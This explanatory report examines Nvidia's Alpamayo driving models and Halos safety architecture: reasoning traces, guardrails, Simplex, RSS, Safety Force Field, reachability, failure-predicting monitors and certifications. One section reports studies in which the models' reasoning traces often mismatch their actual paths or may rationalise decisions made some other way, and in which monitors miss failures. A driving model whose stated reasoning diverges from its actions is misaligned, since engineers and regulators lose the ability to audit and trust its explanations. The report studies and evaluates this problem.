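The model produces a reasoning trace with each path. Nvidia calls this trace a Chain-of-Causation, a short text that gives a driving decision and its cause, such as moving to the right to avoid construction barriers. Nvidia trained the model to produce these texts using recordings of human driving with written explanations. Human annotators wrote some of the explanations, and another AI model wrote many more. The recordings showed what the driver did and what was on the road, but the driver's reasons had to be inferred.

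*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), Nvidia's paper on the model now called Alpamayo 1, describes a vision-language model that first produces the trace as text and a separate component that then generates the path. This component receives the internal representations of both the trace and the camera images. The images can therefore influence the path without going through the trace, so the path may not match the explanation in the trace.

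A customer's car does not run these open models. Nvidia describes them as teachers that stay in the cloud. In a process called distillation, developers train a smaller student model to reproduce a teacher's outputs or internal features. They then reduce the precision of the student's numbers and run it on the Thor chip. One reason to use a smaller model is memory. Alpamayo 2 Super needed about 76 gigabytes in Nvidia's test with seven cameras, and Thor has 64. Alpamayo 2 Edge is small enough for a car. Another reason is time. In the tests in *Alpamayo-R1*, one cycle took 99 milliseconds on a workstation graphics processor, including 70 to produce the reasoning text, while a version that generated only a path took 29 milliseconds.

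The date when Alpamayo reached customers is less clear. Constellation Research reported that Huang said Mercedes cars with Alpamayo would be on the road in the first quarter of 2026. But in August Nvidia expected the first production vehicles with distilled Alpamayo models around late 2026 or early 2027. If the later date is right, the CLAs sold before then ran a different end-to-end model. Either way, tests of an open model are only indirect evidence about the car. A distilled model can match the original in ordinary traffic but perform worse in rare situations, so it needs its own tests.

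### How well the reasoning matches the path

Nvidia says the traces make driving decisions "inspectable and auditable for safety validation". To serve that purpose, a trace should describe the scene accurately, the path should follow the trace, and the trace should reflect what actually determined the path.

Nvidia's own measurements concern the second point, whether the path follows the trace. In *Alpamayo-R1*, software converted each path into simple actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left" and compared them with the behaviour stated in the trace. A trace counted as consistent only if both speed and steering matched. Nvidia started with a model trained to imitate human driving and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better outputs, with different combinations of rewards:

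| Rewards used after imitation training | Reasoning score (out of 5) | Consistency with path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Reasoning and consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Reasoning, consistency and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the quality of the explanations improved them but made them match the path less well. Adding a reward for consistency fixed much of this, but the consistency score of 0.85 should be treated with some caution. The model was trained with the same kind of automatic comparison that was used to score it, and it had only 0.5 billion parameters, a twentieth of the size of the released model. Even with all three rewards, about one trace in six did not match its path.

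An outside test of a full-size model gave less favourable results. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) examined 150 pairs of traces and paths that Alpamayo 1.5 produced in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. They judged 50 of the traces unreliable, usually because the trace cited something the images did not support, such as a car ahead that was really in the next lane. Of the 100 reliable traces, 26 came with a path that did something else, so only 74 of the 150 pairs had a reliable trace and a path that followed it. Traces were reliable in 61 of 75 cases about keeping in lane, but in only 16 of 42 about changing lanes and 3 of 8 about yielding. Yielding matters most for pedestrians, but eight cases is a very small sample. Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, so these are not rates for normal driving.

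Their results also suggest that a mismatch between a trace and its path is a useful warning sign. Among the reliable traces, 7 of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched. Yu and colleagues built monitors that look for mismatches automatically, but false alarms were common and some unsafe paths matched their explanations.

It is harder to test whether a trace reflects what determined the path. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, compared Alpamayo models on 200 samples before and after reinforcement learning. The paths often became more accurate even where the reasoning stayed the same or got worse, which suggests that part of the improvement did not depend on the reasoning text. The team, which includes Nvidia's Marco Pavone, points out that even a fully consistent trace could be a rationalisation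 of a path computed some other way.

However, *VLADriveBench* (Yu et al., 2026) reports that altering Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning changed its driving, while altering that of another driving model, ORION, did not. The experiment used CARLA, a simulator whose images differ from Alpamayo's training data. This difference probably made Alpamayo rely less on the images and more on the reasoning text than it would on a real road, so the measured effects are upper limits.

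The text therefore has some influence on the path but does not fully control it. This makes traces useful to an engineer looking for the cause of a bad decision, but a sensible explanation is not enough reason for a run-time check to accept a path.

### A pedestrian behind a van

Suppose a robotaxi is passing a row of parked vehicles at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second). A pedestrian steps out from behind a van 25 metres ahead and stays in the car's path. Without braking, the car would reach the pedestrian in 1.8 seconds. Full braking on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared, would stop it in 12 metres. The timings that follow are illustrative.

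If the model is right, it plans a path that brakes. With half a second for processing and for the brakes to respond, the car needs to slow at about 6 metres per second squared to stop 2 metres short of the pedestrian. The rule-based stack has also detected the pedestrian, its guardrails confirm that the path stops the car in time, and the control software carries it out. A better model would have slowed down earlier because the van was blocking the view. A car braking fully from 30 km/h stops in little more than 4 metres. Human drivers often slow down when their view is blocked, so a model trained on their driving may too. The rule-based stack cannot detect a hidden pedestrian either, and can enforce a lower speed only if engineers have given it a rule for blocked views.

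Now suppose that the model is wrong and its path continues at 50 km/h, but the rule-based stack detects the pedestrian. The guardrails find that the path and the pedestrian's predicted position overlap, reject the path and brake as hard as possible. The result depends on how long this takes:

| Time from first view to full braking | Distance left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 seconds | 15.3 m | stops 3 m short |
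| 1.0 second | 11.1 m | collision at 14 km/h |
| 1.2 seconds | 8.3 m | collision at 28 km/h |

A half-second delay in braking can turn a near miss into a serious collision, and confirming the detection may take up much of that time. Software that waits for a pedestrian to appear in several camera frames brakes less often for shadows and plastic bags, but it also brakes later for people.

The model can fail to slow down for a pedestrian in two ways. Its trace may describe a pedestrian stepping out while its path does not slow down, which is the failure described by the title of *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026). A monitor that compares the trace with the path could help in this case. If the trace also omits the pedestrian, it agrees with the path, and only separate perception can reveal the danger.

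Finally, both stacks may miss the pedestrian. This could happen if the sun is low, the pedestrian is wearing dark clothes and the rule-based stack relies on the same cameras as the model. The guardrails accept the path because the road appears empty. The evaluator receives the same signals as it would on an empty street, so the agreement between the stacks is falsely reassuring. Emergency braking does not help if it uses the same detections. In a CLA the driver might still brake, but a robotaxi would hit the pedestrian at 50 km/h. Radar would help in this example. How often such failures happen depends on how much the two stacks' causes of failure overlap.

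### Emergency braking and the fallback planner

For the pedestrian, emergency braking and a fallback planner would do almost the same thing. On a motorway their tasks are very different.

Emergency braking only has to detect that a collision is close and then brake. Braking late still helps, because a car that slows from 50 km/h to 28 before hitting someone has lost about 70 per cent of its kinetic energy. Carmakers usually set the system to act at the last moment, partly because the driver normally acts first and partly because needless hard braking can cause a rear-end crash. The function ends once the car has stopped, even if the car is in the middle lane.

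A fallback planner has to get the car to a safe place. Suppose the guardrails reject several of the model's paths in a row while the robotaxi is in the middle lane. The last path they accepted covers 6.4 seconds at most, and reaching the hard shoulder may take 30 seconds. The rule-based stack has to do all the driving for the rest of that time, starting from wherever the model left the car, which may be halfway across a lane marking. It therefore needs a usable plan ready at every moment. The guardrails should also reject any path that would leave the car where the fallback planner could not continue.

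Keeping the second stack "simpler", as Huang described it, is difficult because software that can cross a busy motorway at night in the rain needs many of the abilities of the model it replaces, and each one adds to the work of verification. Developers can reduce this difficulty by narrowing the operational design domain. A robotaxi that stays on city streets below 50 km/h can often stop at the kerb within seconds, so its fallback planner can be less capable. A Level 2 car avoids most of the problem because it has a driver. Good emergency-braking results, such as those behind the CLA's five-star Euro NCAP rating, are therefore little evidence of how well a fallback planner works.

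### What Nvidia has not published

Nvidia's public descriptions, including Nvidia's main Halos page, give the general arrangement but omit details that an outsider would need to judge how well it works:

- Switching rules: whether the evaluator judges the situation, the model's confidence, the path or a combination, and when the model may drive again after a fallback.
- Thresholds: how close to a pedestrian a path may come, and how certain a detection must be before the guardrails act on it. Strict settings cause needless braking, while loose ones let dangerous paths through.
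- Shared parts: which sensors each stack uses, whether the stacks have any neural networks or training data in common, and whether they run on the same Thor chip.
- Use of the traces: whether the student model in the car produces them, and whether any check on board uses them.
- Intervention rates: how often the guardrails reject a path, and how often they are right to do so.

The intervention rate would be informative only alongside the number of dangerous paths the checker failed to stop. A low rate could mean that the driving model is very good or that the checker misses most of the model's mistakes. Nvidia's customers may have some of this information, but the public descriptions don't include it.

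### Other companies' designs and other software on Hyperion

General Motors has described a design with more overlap between the driving software and its checks. In GM's *Compound AI*, guardrails directly check the proposed path against physics, drivable space and safety margins. The guardrails can use perception outputs from the same learned encoders that feed the path generator. This saves computing power and, unlike a pure end-to-end design, gives engineers an object list to inspect. But if a shared encoder misses a pedestrian, the error can affect both the path and the check.

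Waymo's robotaxis reportedly use a distilled student model too. According to *shadow mode*, a set of second-hand notes on a personal website, a separate onboard validation layer checks every path before the car follows it. This resembles Nvidia's guardrails, but it is unclear from the notes whether the layer can also plan a complete route to safety.

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has long promoted a design called True Redundancy. One subsystem perceives the road with cameras alone, while another uses radar and lidar, and each is supposed to be good enough to drive by itself. Mobileye seeks independence mainly through different sensors, whereas Nvidia publicly emphasises different kinds of software. Low sun, for example, should affect only Mobileye's camera subsystem. A mistake in the software that combines the two subsystems' outputs could still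 affect both.

Tesla is at the other end of the range, at least in Huang's description. Briefly's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang explains difference between Tesla FSD and Alpamayo* quotes him as calling Tesla's Full Self-Driving software "one large model trained end to end". He was praising the model, so his failure to mention a second stack does not show that Tesla has no run-time checks. In the CES keynote he said that Nvidia had the only car in the world with both kinds of stack running. Whether that is true depends partly on whether a validation layer that can only reject paths counts as a stack, since it does much less than a stack that can drive.

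Some Hyperion vehicles use none of Nvidia's driving models. Nvidia lists a robotaxi programme in Munich from Uber and Autobrains, in addition to Nissan's programme with Wayve and VinFast's with Autobrains. Nvidia also says that Wayve is not an Alpamayo partner.

These companies could still use Nvidia's guardrails, since Nvidia says that Halos Applications can work with end-to-end models such as Alpamayo. The outside model would have to deliver its path in a form that the guardrails accept, and engineers would have to readjust the thresholds for its driving style. In a looser arrangement, the model could output a high-level action such as "yield" or "change lanes", as Alpamayo 2 Super can, and a conventional planner would turn it into a path. Or the company could supply its own checks and use only Nvidia's hardware and operating system. Nvidia does not specify in its descriptions of Halos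 Applications which of these arrangements the Wayve and Autobrains vehicles will have.

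## What theory and experiments say about run-time monitors

Nvidia's guardrails belong to an old family of designs in which simple software supervises complicated software. Most research on these designs comes from outside Nvidia, but it helps establish the conditions under which a simple checker can make untrusted driving software safe. Some of those conditions are hard to meet on a public road.

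### Taking over while recovery is still possible

Suppose a company wants to use a fast sorting program that nobody has verified. A checker confirms that each result is in order and that no item is missing. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead, so the company always gets a correct list, however bad the fast program is.

Sha (2001) called this principle "using simplicity to control complexity". Engineers call the version for physical systems the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller without any safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which controller to use. Engineers first used Simplex to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. Crenshaw (2008) summarises the aim as keeping the safety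 of the simple controller while gaining the features of the high-performance one.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares run-time monitoring to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, and identifies the rule for switching control as the main difficulty. The instructor has to brake early enough to prevent a crash, but not at every wobble, or the student would do little of the driving.

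The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still recover. Suppose a robotaxi is driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary lorry, and its safe controller takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 4 m/s². The car travels 10 metres before it starts braking and another 50 while braking, so it needs 60 metres to stop. A monitor that checks every tenth of a second can't wait until the gap is 60 metres, because the driving model might accelerate before the next check. If the car can accelerate at 3 m/s², the monitor has to switch at about 64 metres. At that point the lorry is still three seconds away, and the model may have been about to brake by itself.

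A Simplex monitor checks whether the car could still recover if the model took the worst action available to it. The confidence test that Jensen Huang described at CES does not check this.

Driving is harder to supervise than sorting. The sorting checker has the whole list and can determine whether the answer is right, whereas a driving monitor has only what its sensors and detection software provide. Rejecting a list also does no harm because the program can sort it again, but a car that has already entered a junction can't undo that move.

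A path can also pass every immediate check and still cause trouble later. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes experiments in a highway simulator with deliberately faulty high-level commands. Conventional run-time safety checks did not detect these faults, because the car remained safe from moment to moment while its mission became infeasible. The car completed a higher share of missions when a monitor predicted the consequences of each command before accepting it. For a robotaxi, a similar fault might be a series of collision-free lane choices that takes the car past the last place where it could stop.

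Nvidia's two-stack design resembles Simplex, with the end-to-end model as the high-performance controller and the rule-based stack as the safe one. But Simplex's guarantee depends on the safe controller being simple enough to verify, so it applies to Nvidia's design only to the extent that engineers can verify the rule-based stack.

### A formula for following distance

To decide when recovery is still possible, a monitor needs a definition of a safe distance. The best-known one comes from Mobileye, Nvidia's competitor. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which turns common-sense rules such as "do not hit someone from behind" into mathematics. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the smallest safe gap is:

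d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the speed of the rear car and u the speed of the front car. The rear car takes time t to respond, may accelerate at up to a during that time, and then brakes at b or harder. The front car brakes at no more than B. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s and the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². The rear car takes half a second to respond, during which it may accelerate at 3 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s².

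| Part of the formula | Distance |
|---|---|
| Rear car travels at its original speed during the response | 10.0 m |
| Extra distance if it is accelerating | 0.4 m |
| Rear car brakes from 21.5 m/s at 4 m/s² | 57.8 m |
| Front car's own stopping distance, subtracted | −25.0 m |
| Smallest safe gap | 43.2 m |

At 20 m/s, 43 metres is a gap of just over two seconds, close to what driving instructors recommend. The required gap depends heavily on the assumed braking. If the rear car could also count on braking at 8 m/s², 14 metres would be enough. If it had to allow for a front car that stops instantly, it would need 68 metres, and other drivers would keep cutting into the gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set these values, because setting them means deciding what a driver may reasonably expect of others.

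When the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear car must start braking within its response time, at b or harder, and continue until the gap is safe again. The proof that it never hits the front car works by induction. The rear car starts at a safe distance, and if the gap becomes unsafe, the required braking either restores a safe distance or stops the car before contact. The same reasoning applies each time the gap becomes unsafe again. With several cars nearby, the software calculates a limit for each one separately and obeys the strictest, which limits the amount of computation.

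Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the goal of RSS as rules that guarantee collision avoidance "as a mathematical theorem". In mixed traffic, RSS is meant to guarantee only that the car never causes an accident, though it may still be in one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian waiting at a red light on a crossing. The car may approach at normal speed, and if the pedestrian steps out too late for it to stop, the car is not responsible. RSS does not estimate how often such collisions happen, which a passenger or regulator may also want to know.

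### Nvidia's Safety Force Field

Nvidia has developed a method of its own, the Safety Force Field (SFF), described by Nistér, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field*. It works in four steps:

1. The software assigns every road user a safety procedure. For a car, this normally means braking firmly to a stop while staying in lane.
2. It calculates the space that each road user could occupy at each moment while carrying out the procedure, from the gentlest braking that the procedure permits to the hardest that is physically possible. Nvidia calls the result a claimed set.
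3. If the car's claimed set is about to overlap with another, the car must do at least as much to reduce the overlap as its safety procedure would.
4. From the permitted combinations of steering and braking, the software chooses the one that changes the main planner's command least.

Suppose two cars are approaching each other in a single lane, each travelling at 20 m/s with a safety procedure that brakes at 4 m/s². Each car needs 50 metres to stop, so their claimed sets touch when they are 100 metres apart. If both start braking by then, they stop just before they meet. The proof depends on a car's claimed set not growing while the car carries out its safety procedure. If every car starts the procedure before the sets overlap, the sets never overlap and the cars never collide.

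SFF considers forward and sideways movement together. In congested traffic, a car merging slowly is often close to its neighbour both lengthways and sideways, although the movement is safe. According to Nistér and colleagues, a method that requires a safe distance in at least one of those directions would forbid the merge.

SFF also leaves traffic rules to other software. If a pedestrian steps out against a red light, SFF requires braking regardless of who has priority. This makes the check more independent, since an error in recognising a traffic light cannot disable collision avoidance.

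SFF also has a rule for the van example in the previous section. The rule assumes that unseen people may be present behind parked vehicles, with reasonable limits on their speed. Suppose a pedestrian could step out 10 metres ahead, and the car needs 0.7 seconds to reach full braking at 8 m/s². The car can stop in time only if it is driving no faster than about 30 km/h. The rule can therefore slow the car before any sensor detects a pedestrian.

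Ng's *Eliminating Collisions with Safety Force Field* describes SFF as an independent supervisor that can veto and correct the commands of a human or automated driver. Nvidia supplied an example program, *Safety Force Field Sample*, with DriveWorks 3.5, a release marked "for Test and Development only". Nvidia's public descriptions don't make clear whether the guardrails in Halos Applications use SFF, so the proof about SFF cannot be treated as a proof about Halos OS.

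### Reachability and safety zones

RSS and SFF both prescribe a particular response, usually braking. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a more general method that finds every situation from which a car can still avoid a collision, whatever another road user does within set limits.

*Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations* (2022) describes the calculation as a game between a car trying to avoid a collision and another road user assumed to be trying to cause one. The calculation starts from collisions and works backwards in time, marking each situation from which the other road user could force a collision whatever the car does. It produces a safety margin for every situation, and a set of steering and braking commands that keep the margin from shrinking.

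The simplest case is a car approaching a fixed obstacle, with no room to steer around it:

margin = distance − v² / 2b

At 20 m/s, the car needs 25 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s². If the obstacle is 30 metres away, the margin is 5 metres. If it is 20 metres away, the margin is −5 metres, and no command can prevent the collision.

With two moving vehicles, the calculation must cover their relative position (two coordinates), their relative direction and both speeds. A grid with 50 values for each of these five quantities has more than 300 million points. Engineers therefore often do the heaviest computation in advance, and the vehicle reuses the results. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains that a solution for a robot and one obstacle can be reused for every similar obstacle, but that the robot must still combine the separate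 safety conditions as it moves. This can be difficult because a swerve that avoids a cyclist may lead into a bus.

Nvidia has used reachability to test perception. In *Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation*, Topan, Leung and colleagues (2022) used it to define zones around the car in which an obstacle matters for safety. A test that counts a missed pedestrian 15 metres ahead the same as a missed parked car 100 metres behind gives a poor picture of safety, because the first is dangerous and the second usually isn't. In *Refining Obstacle Perception Safety Zones via Maneuver-Based Decomposition*, Nvidia researchers later noted that the zones were typically larger than necessary and proposed dividing them by manoeuvre.

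Nvidia uses these zones in its current safety work, but in the June 2026 brief Topan and colleagues list them among the tools for analysing simulation results. Those tools deliberately flag too many events, and people then review the results. A car has no time for such a review, so the use of safety zones in testing is not evidence that Halos OS calculates them on the road.

### What the guarantees assume

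All three methods depend on limits to what other road users do and on correct information about where they are.

| Method | Assumption about others | Information the car needs |
|---|---|---|
| RSS | They brake and accelerate within set limits | Gaps, speeds and routes |
| Safety Force Field | They also carry out their own safety procedures | Positions, shapes and speeds within stated margins |
| Reachability | They may act as badly as possible, but only within set limits | The state of each relevant road user |

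In the RSS example, the rear car kept 43 metres behind the front car, on the assumption that the front car would brake at no more than 8 m/s². If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² because it has better tyres, it stops in 20 metres instead of 25. A rear car that brakes only at the required 4 m/s² then hits it at about 23 km/h. In practice the rear car would probably brake harder, but the proof no longer guarantees that it will stop in time.

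It is harder to set limits on how far pedestrians might move. In one RSS example, someone standing in a residential street may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² for half a second and must then slow down at the same rate, which allows only half a metre of movement. A child who keeps running will go much further. SFF can use the more cautious assumption that a pedestrian may run in any direction as fast as possible, but applying this to everyone on the pavement would make a car drive very slowly through a busy street.

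A measurement error has a similar effect to a wrong assumption about braking. If the rear car measures the gap as 43 metres when it is really 39, it may hit the front car at about 20 km/h. Nistér and colleagues allow for this by using the most pessimistic value in each measurement's confidence interval.

But a pedestrian who is missing from the object list has no confidence interval, so SFF creates no claimed set for that person, finds no overlap and accepts the model's path. Nistér and colleagues rely on redundant perception to catch such errors. The software runs the calculation separately for at least three perception systems and permits the actions that a majority of them allow. If two of three systems miss the pedestrian, the software lets the car continue. Ng writes that collisions are impossible if all road users comply with SFF and if perception and vehicle controls stay "within expected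 design margins". Measurements are needed to determine how often perception leaves those margins.

### Experiments on predicting failures

Researchers have therefore built monitors that try to predict a driving model's mistakes from data. Some detect scenes unlike the model's training data, on the theory that the model is more likely to fail in them. Others learn from past failures which signals tend to come before a mistake. The experiments below used software from other companies and from universities, not Alpamayo or Halos OS.

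*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) compared the two approaches. One test used LaneSegNet, a network that maps lanes from camera images, on 4,439 frames of recorded driving. A frame counted as a failure if the predicted lane lines were on average more than half a metre from the true ones. The score below is the probability that a monitor rates a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen good frame, so guessing would score 0.5.

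| Basis of the monitor | Score |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar patterns inside the network | 0.64 to 0.73 |
| Patterns inside the network, trained on past errors | 0.78 |
| The network's outputs, trained on past errors | 0.83 |
| Inside patterns and outputs together | 0.81 |

Unfamiliarity helped predict failures, but less well than monitors trained on actual errors. Even the better monitors missed many failures. After the output-based monitor rejected the 20 per cent of frames it rated riskiest, about a third of the remaining frames were failures.

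Advani and colleagues also tested VAD, an end-to-end driving model. They tried to predict when its planned path would differ from the recorded one by more than 2 metres on average. They counted such a difference as an error, though it was not always dangerous. A monitor with access to the model's internal planning data scored 0.87. A monitor that used only the car's motion, the navigation command and the planned path scored 0.92, and adding the internal data did not clearly improve it. They found the same when they counted other failures, such as paths that came too close to other road users.

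This is encouraging for companies that want to run another developer's model under Nvidia's guardrails, because a monitor may not need access to the network's internals. But a monitor of this kind learns which paths and speeds tend to go wrong, so it does not detect a pedestrian the model missed.

In *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) measured how much warning a monitor can give. They let three end-to-end models drive 220 simulated routes in CARLA and recorded collisions, missed red lights and stop signs, and departures from the route. For each model, they trained a small monitor on the model's internal data from 132 routes, tuned it on 44 more and tested it on the last 44. The monitor had to raise an alarm within the two seconds before a failure.

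The main comparison used an alarm threshold that caused false alarms on no more than 5 per cent of ordinary frames. This threshold was chosen using the test routes themselves, which favours the monitor. A stricter test used a threshold fixed beforehand and 220 new routes.

| Driving model | Failures flagged, main test | Mean warning, main test | Failures flagged, new routes | False-alarm frames, new routes |
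|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 50% | 0.7 s | 72% | 6.4% |
| UniAD | 73% | 1.1 s | 72% | 5.5% |
| VAD | 71% | 1.2 s | 69% | 2.7% |

The monitors missed between a quarter and half of the failures in the main test, and about three in ten on the new routes. The mean warning time counts each missed failure as zero seconds. For UniAD, the monitor gave an average of about 1.6 seconds of warning for the failures it caught. A car at 50 km/h covers 22 metres in that time and can stop in 12 metres once its brakes are fully applied, so the warning is often long enough to be useful. However, warnings tended to be shorter on routes with collisions involving vehicles and pedestrians than on routes with fixed-object collisions or traffic violations.

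False alarms would be a bigger obstacle in a real car. If they occur in 5 per cent of frames, the alarm is on for three minutes in every hour of ordinary driving. If the driving model makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours, the monitor produces 500 hours of false alarms for each mistake. No operator could let such a monitor stop the car every time the alarm came on. The monitor could instead make the car slow down slightly or trigger a more careful check, which would then have to distinguish the real danger from the false alarms.

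A modular driving system may give a monitor more signals to use. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) tested a collision monitor on Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, also in CARLA. The monitor combined signals from several modules over time and gave median warnings of 2.8 to 4.2 seconds. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, it identified up to 37.8 percentage points more of the dangerous frames than the monitors it was compared with. The scenarios and definitions differ from those of Liang and colleagues, so the longer warnings do not prove that modular software is easier to monitor. Cheng and colleagues also searched for situations that the monitor missed and retrained it on them. Their search found more of these situations than choosing new scenarios at random did.

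The uncertainty signals in Nvidia's 2025 flow diagram may come from monitors related to the ones in these experiments. Nvidia writes in its safety report that it "is exploring" the use of learned predictions to judge which perception failures are dangerous. Neither document gives a rate of missed failures or false alarms. The reasoning monitors that Yu and colleagues tried on Alpamayo 1.5 are closer to Nvidia's products than the monitors in any of these experiments.

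### When the driver and the monitor fail together

A monitor can miss some mistakes and still make a car much safer, provided that it doesn't miss the same ones for the same reasons as the model. Suppose a driving model makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor misses one mistake in 1,000. If the misses are independent of what caused the mistake, the rate of undetected mistakes is:

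10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour

That is one in 10 million hours, the looser end of the usual target for fatal crashes. Now suppose that 1 per cent of the model's mistakes have a cause that also defeats the monitor, such as low sun in a camera that both of them use. The monitor still misses only one in 1,000 of the others:

10⁻⁴ × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

The rate is now eleven times higher, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the shared causes. Making the monitor ten times better at catching the other mistakes would reduce the total only to about 1.0 × 10⁻⁶. Giving the monitor a different sensor would be more effective.

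These figures are invented, and a miss rate of one in 1,000 is far better than any result in the experiments above. If the monitor missed three mistakes in ten, the rate would be 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour even without shared causes. Guardrails with their own perception may do much better than the monitors in those experiments.

Proving by road testing that the monitor fails independently of the model would take as long as testing the whole car. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the monitor misses fewer than one in 1,000 of the model's mistakes, engineers would need to observe about 3,000 mistakes and see the monitor catch them all. At one mistake per 10,000 hours, that takes 30 million hours of driving. That much driving without an undetected mistake would directly support the target of one undetected mistake per 10 million hours. A monitor reduces the testing burden only if engineers have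 some other reason to believe that it fails in different situations from the model, or can produce many realistic mistakes in simulation.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on such a reason. In their design, three sensing subsystems vote on whether a situation is dangerous. They do not assume complete independence, but let a factor c measure how much more often two subsystems fail together than independence would predict. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability p, and reports a false one with probability p, the chance that the vote is wrong is at most:

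6cp²

With p at one in 100,000 hours and c equal to 1, the result is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which meets their target of 10⁻⁹. They conclude that testing each subsystem on roughly 100,000 hours of data could replace a billion hours of testing the whole system. But c has to stay below about 1.7 to meet the target, and it is 11 in the example of the model and monitor above. Separate tests of each subsystem cannot measure c, because that requires observing how often the subsystems fail together.

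### Knight and Leveson's experiment and the case for different sensors

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986, using conventional programs. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. Each version decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers then ran every version on the same million randomly generated inputs.

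The programs were fairly reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. Different students had made mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem, so writing the programs separately did not make their failures independent.

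Sha also questioned the common belief that diversity makes software robust, and proposed making the backup simpler. Simplicity can reduce mistakes in the backup's own code, but not in the object list the backup receives.

Most failures in the experiment affected only one version, so comparing several versions would still have caught many errors. The experiment also provides no figure for driving software, because it tested small student programs that all received identical inputs. Defenders of redundant driving systems can argue that their subsystems receive different information. Radar's typical errors, such as false detections from metal objects, are largely unrelated to a camera's.

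Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend this argument to sensors that work poorly in the same weather. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but it can cause different mistakes, such as a camera missing an object while lidar reports one that isn't there. In such conditions, a sensor can also trigger the car to slow down, which makes both missed objects and needless braking less dangerous.

This is a good argument for using different sensors, though some causes of failure can still affect both stacks. A van can hide a pedestrian from a camera and a lidar at once. Two detectors with different sensors may both have been trained on data with very few wheelchairs. And if one piece of software combines all the sensor data before either stack receives it, a mistake there affects both.

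Nvidia's safety report makes a similar case for diversity, stating that the company's modular driving software performs each major function with "multiple redundant and diverse methods" and combines different neural networks with several types of sensor. This description of the design is relevant to the rule-based stack but does not include a measured rate of shared failures. Nvidia could estimate that rate by collecting scenes in which the end-to-end model plans a dangerous path, running the rule-based stack on the same sensor data, and counting how often that stack accepts the path.

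## What the certificates and assessments cover

Several outside bodies have examined parts of Halos OS and the hardware it runs on. Most of their announced findings come from TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland, two separate German testing companies. The findings cover narrow matters, such as how Nvidia develops software and how well a chip detects its own faults. They do not include how often the two driving stacks fail together or how often the learned model drives badly.

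### Who examined what

Certificates, assessments and inspections differ in strength. A certificate is the examining body's formal statement that an item conforms to a standard. An assessment is an expert judgement that may cover only one stage of the work. Nvidia says TÜV SÜD examined Xavier, an older driving chip, in three stages: the development process, the chip's architecture and the finished chip. A "concept assessment" covers the design and does not establish whether the finished product conforms. An inspection compares an item, or the documents about it, with a list of requirements. When Nvidia calls a product "compliant" without naming an examiner, the claim is its own.

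The older entries below come from Nvidia's *Driving Toward a Safer Future*, published in April 2023, and from Nvidia's safety report. Several of the newer ones come from GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Halos for Robotics to improve robot AI compute and safety*. The dates refer to the announcements, which rarely include a certificate's own date, number or conditions.

| Item | Examiner | Standard | Finding | Announced |
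|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRIVE OS 5.2 | TÜV SÜD | ISO 26262, ASIL B | Certified | by December 2022 |
| Core development processes | TÜV SÜD | ISO 26262, ASIL D | Certified | by April 2023 |
| Orin chip | TÜV SÜD | ISO 26262, ASIL D for development, ASIL B for random faults | Assessed, concept and product | by April 2023 |
| Orin board | TÜV SÜD | ISO 26262, ASIL D | Assessed, concept only | by April 2023 |
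| Cybersecurity process | TÜV SÜD | ISO/SAE 21434 | Certified | January 2025 |
| Level 2 driving system, parts common to all carmakers | TÜV Rheinland | UN requirements for complex electronics | Assessed | January 2025 |
| DriveOS 6.0, QNX safety configurations | TÜV SÜD | ISO 26262, ASIL D | Certified | by May 2025 |
| Halos Core, no version given | TÜV SÜD | ISO 26262 | Certified, according to GamesBeat | June 2026 |
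| Thor chip | TÜV SÜD | ISO 26262 | Inspected, according to GamesBeat; Nvidia states the grades | June 2026 |
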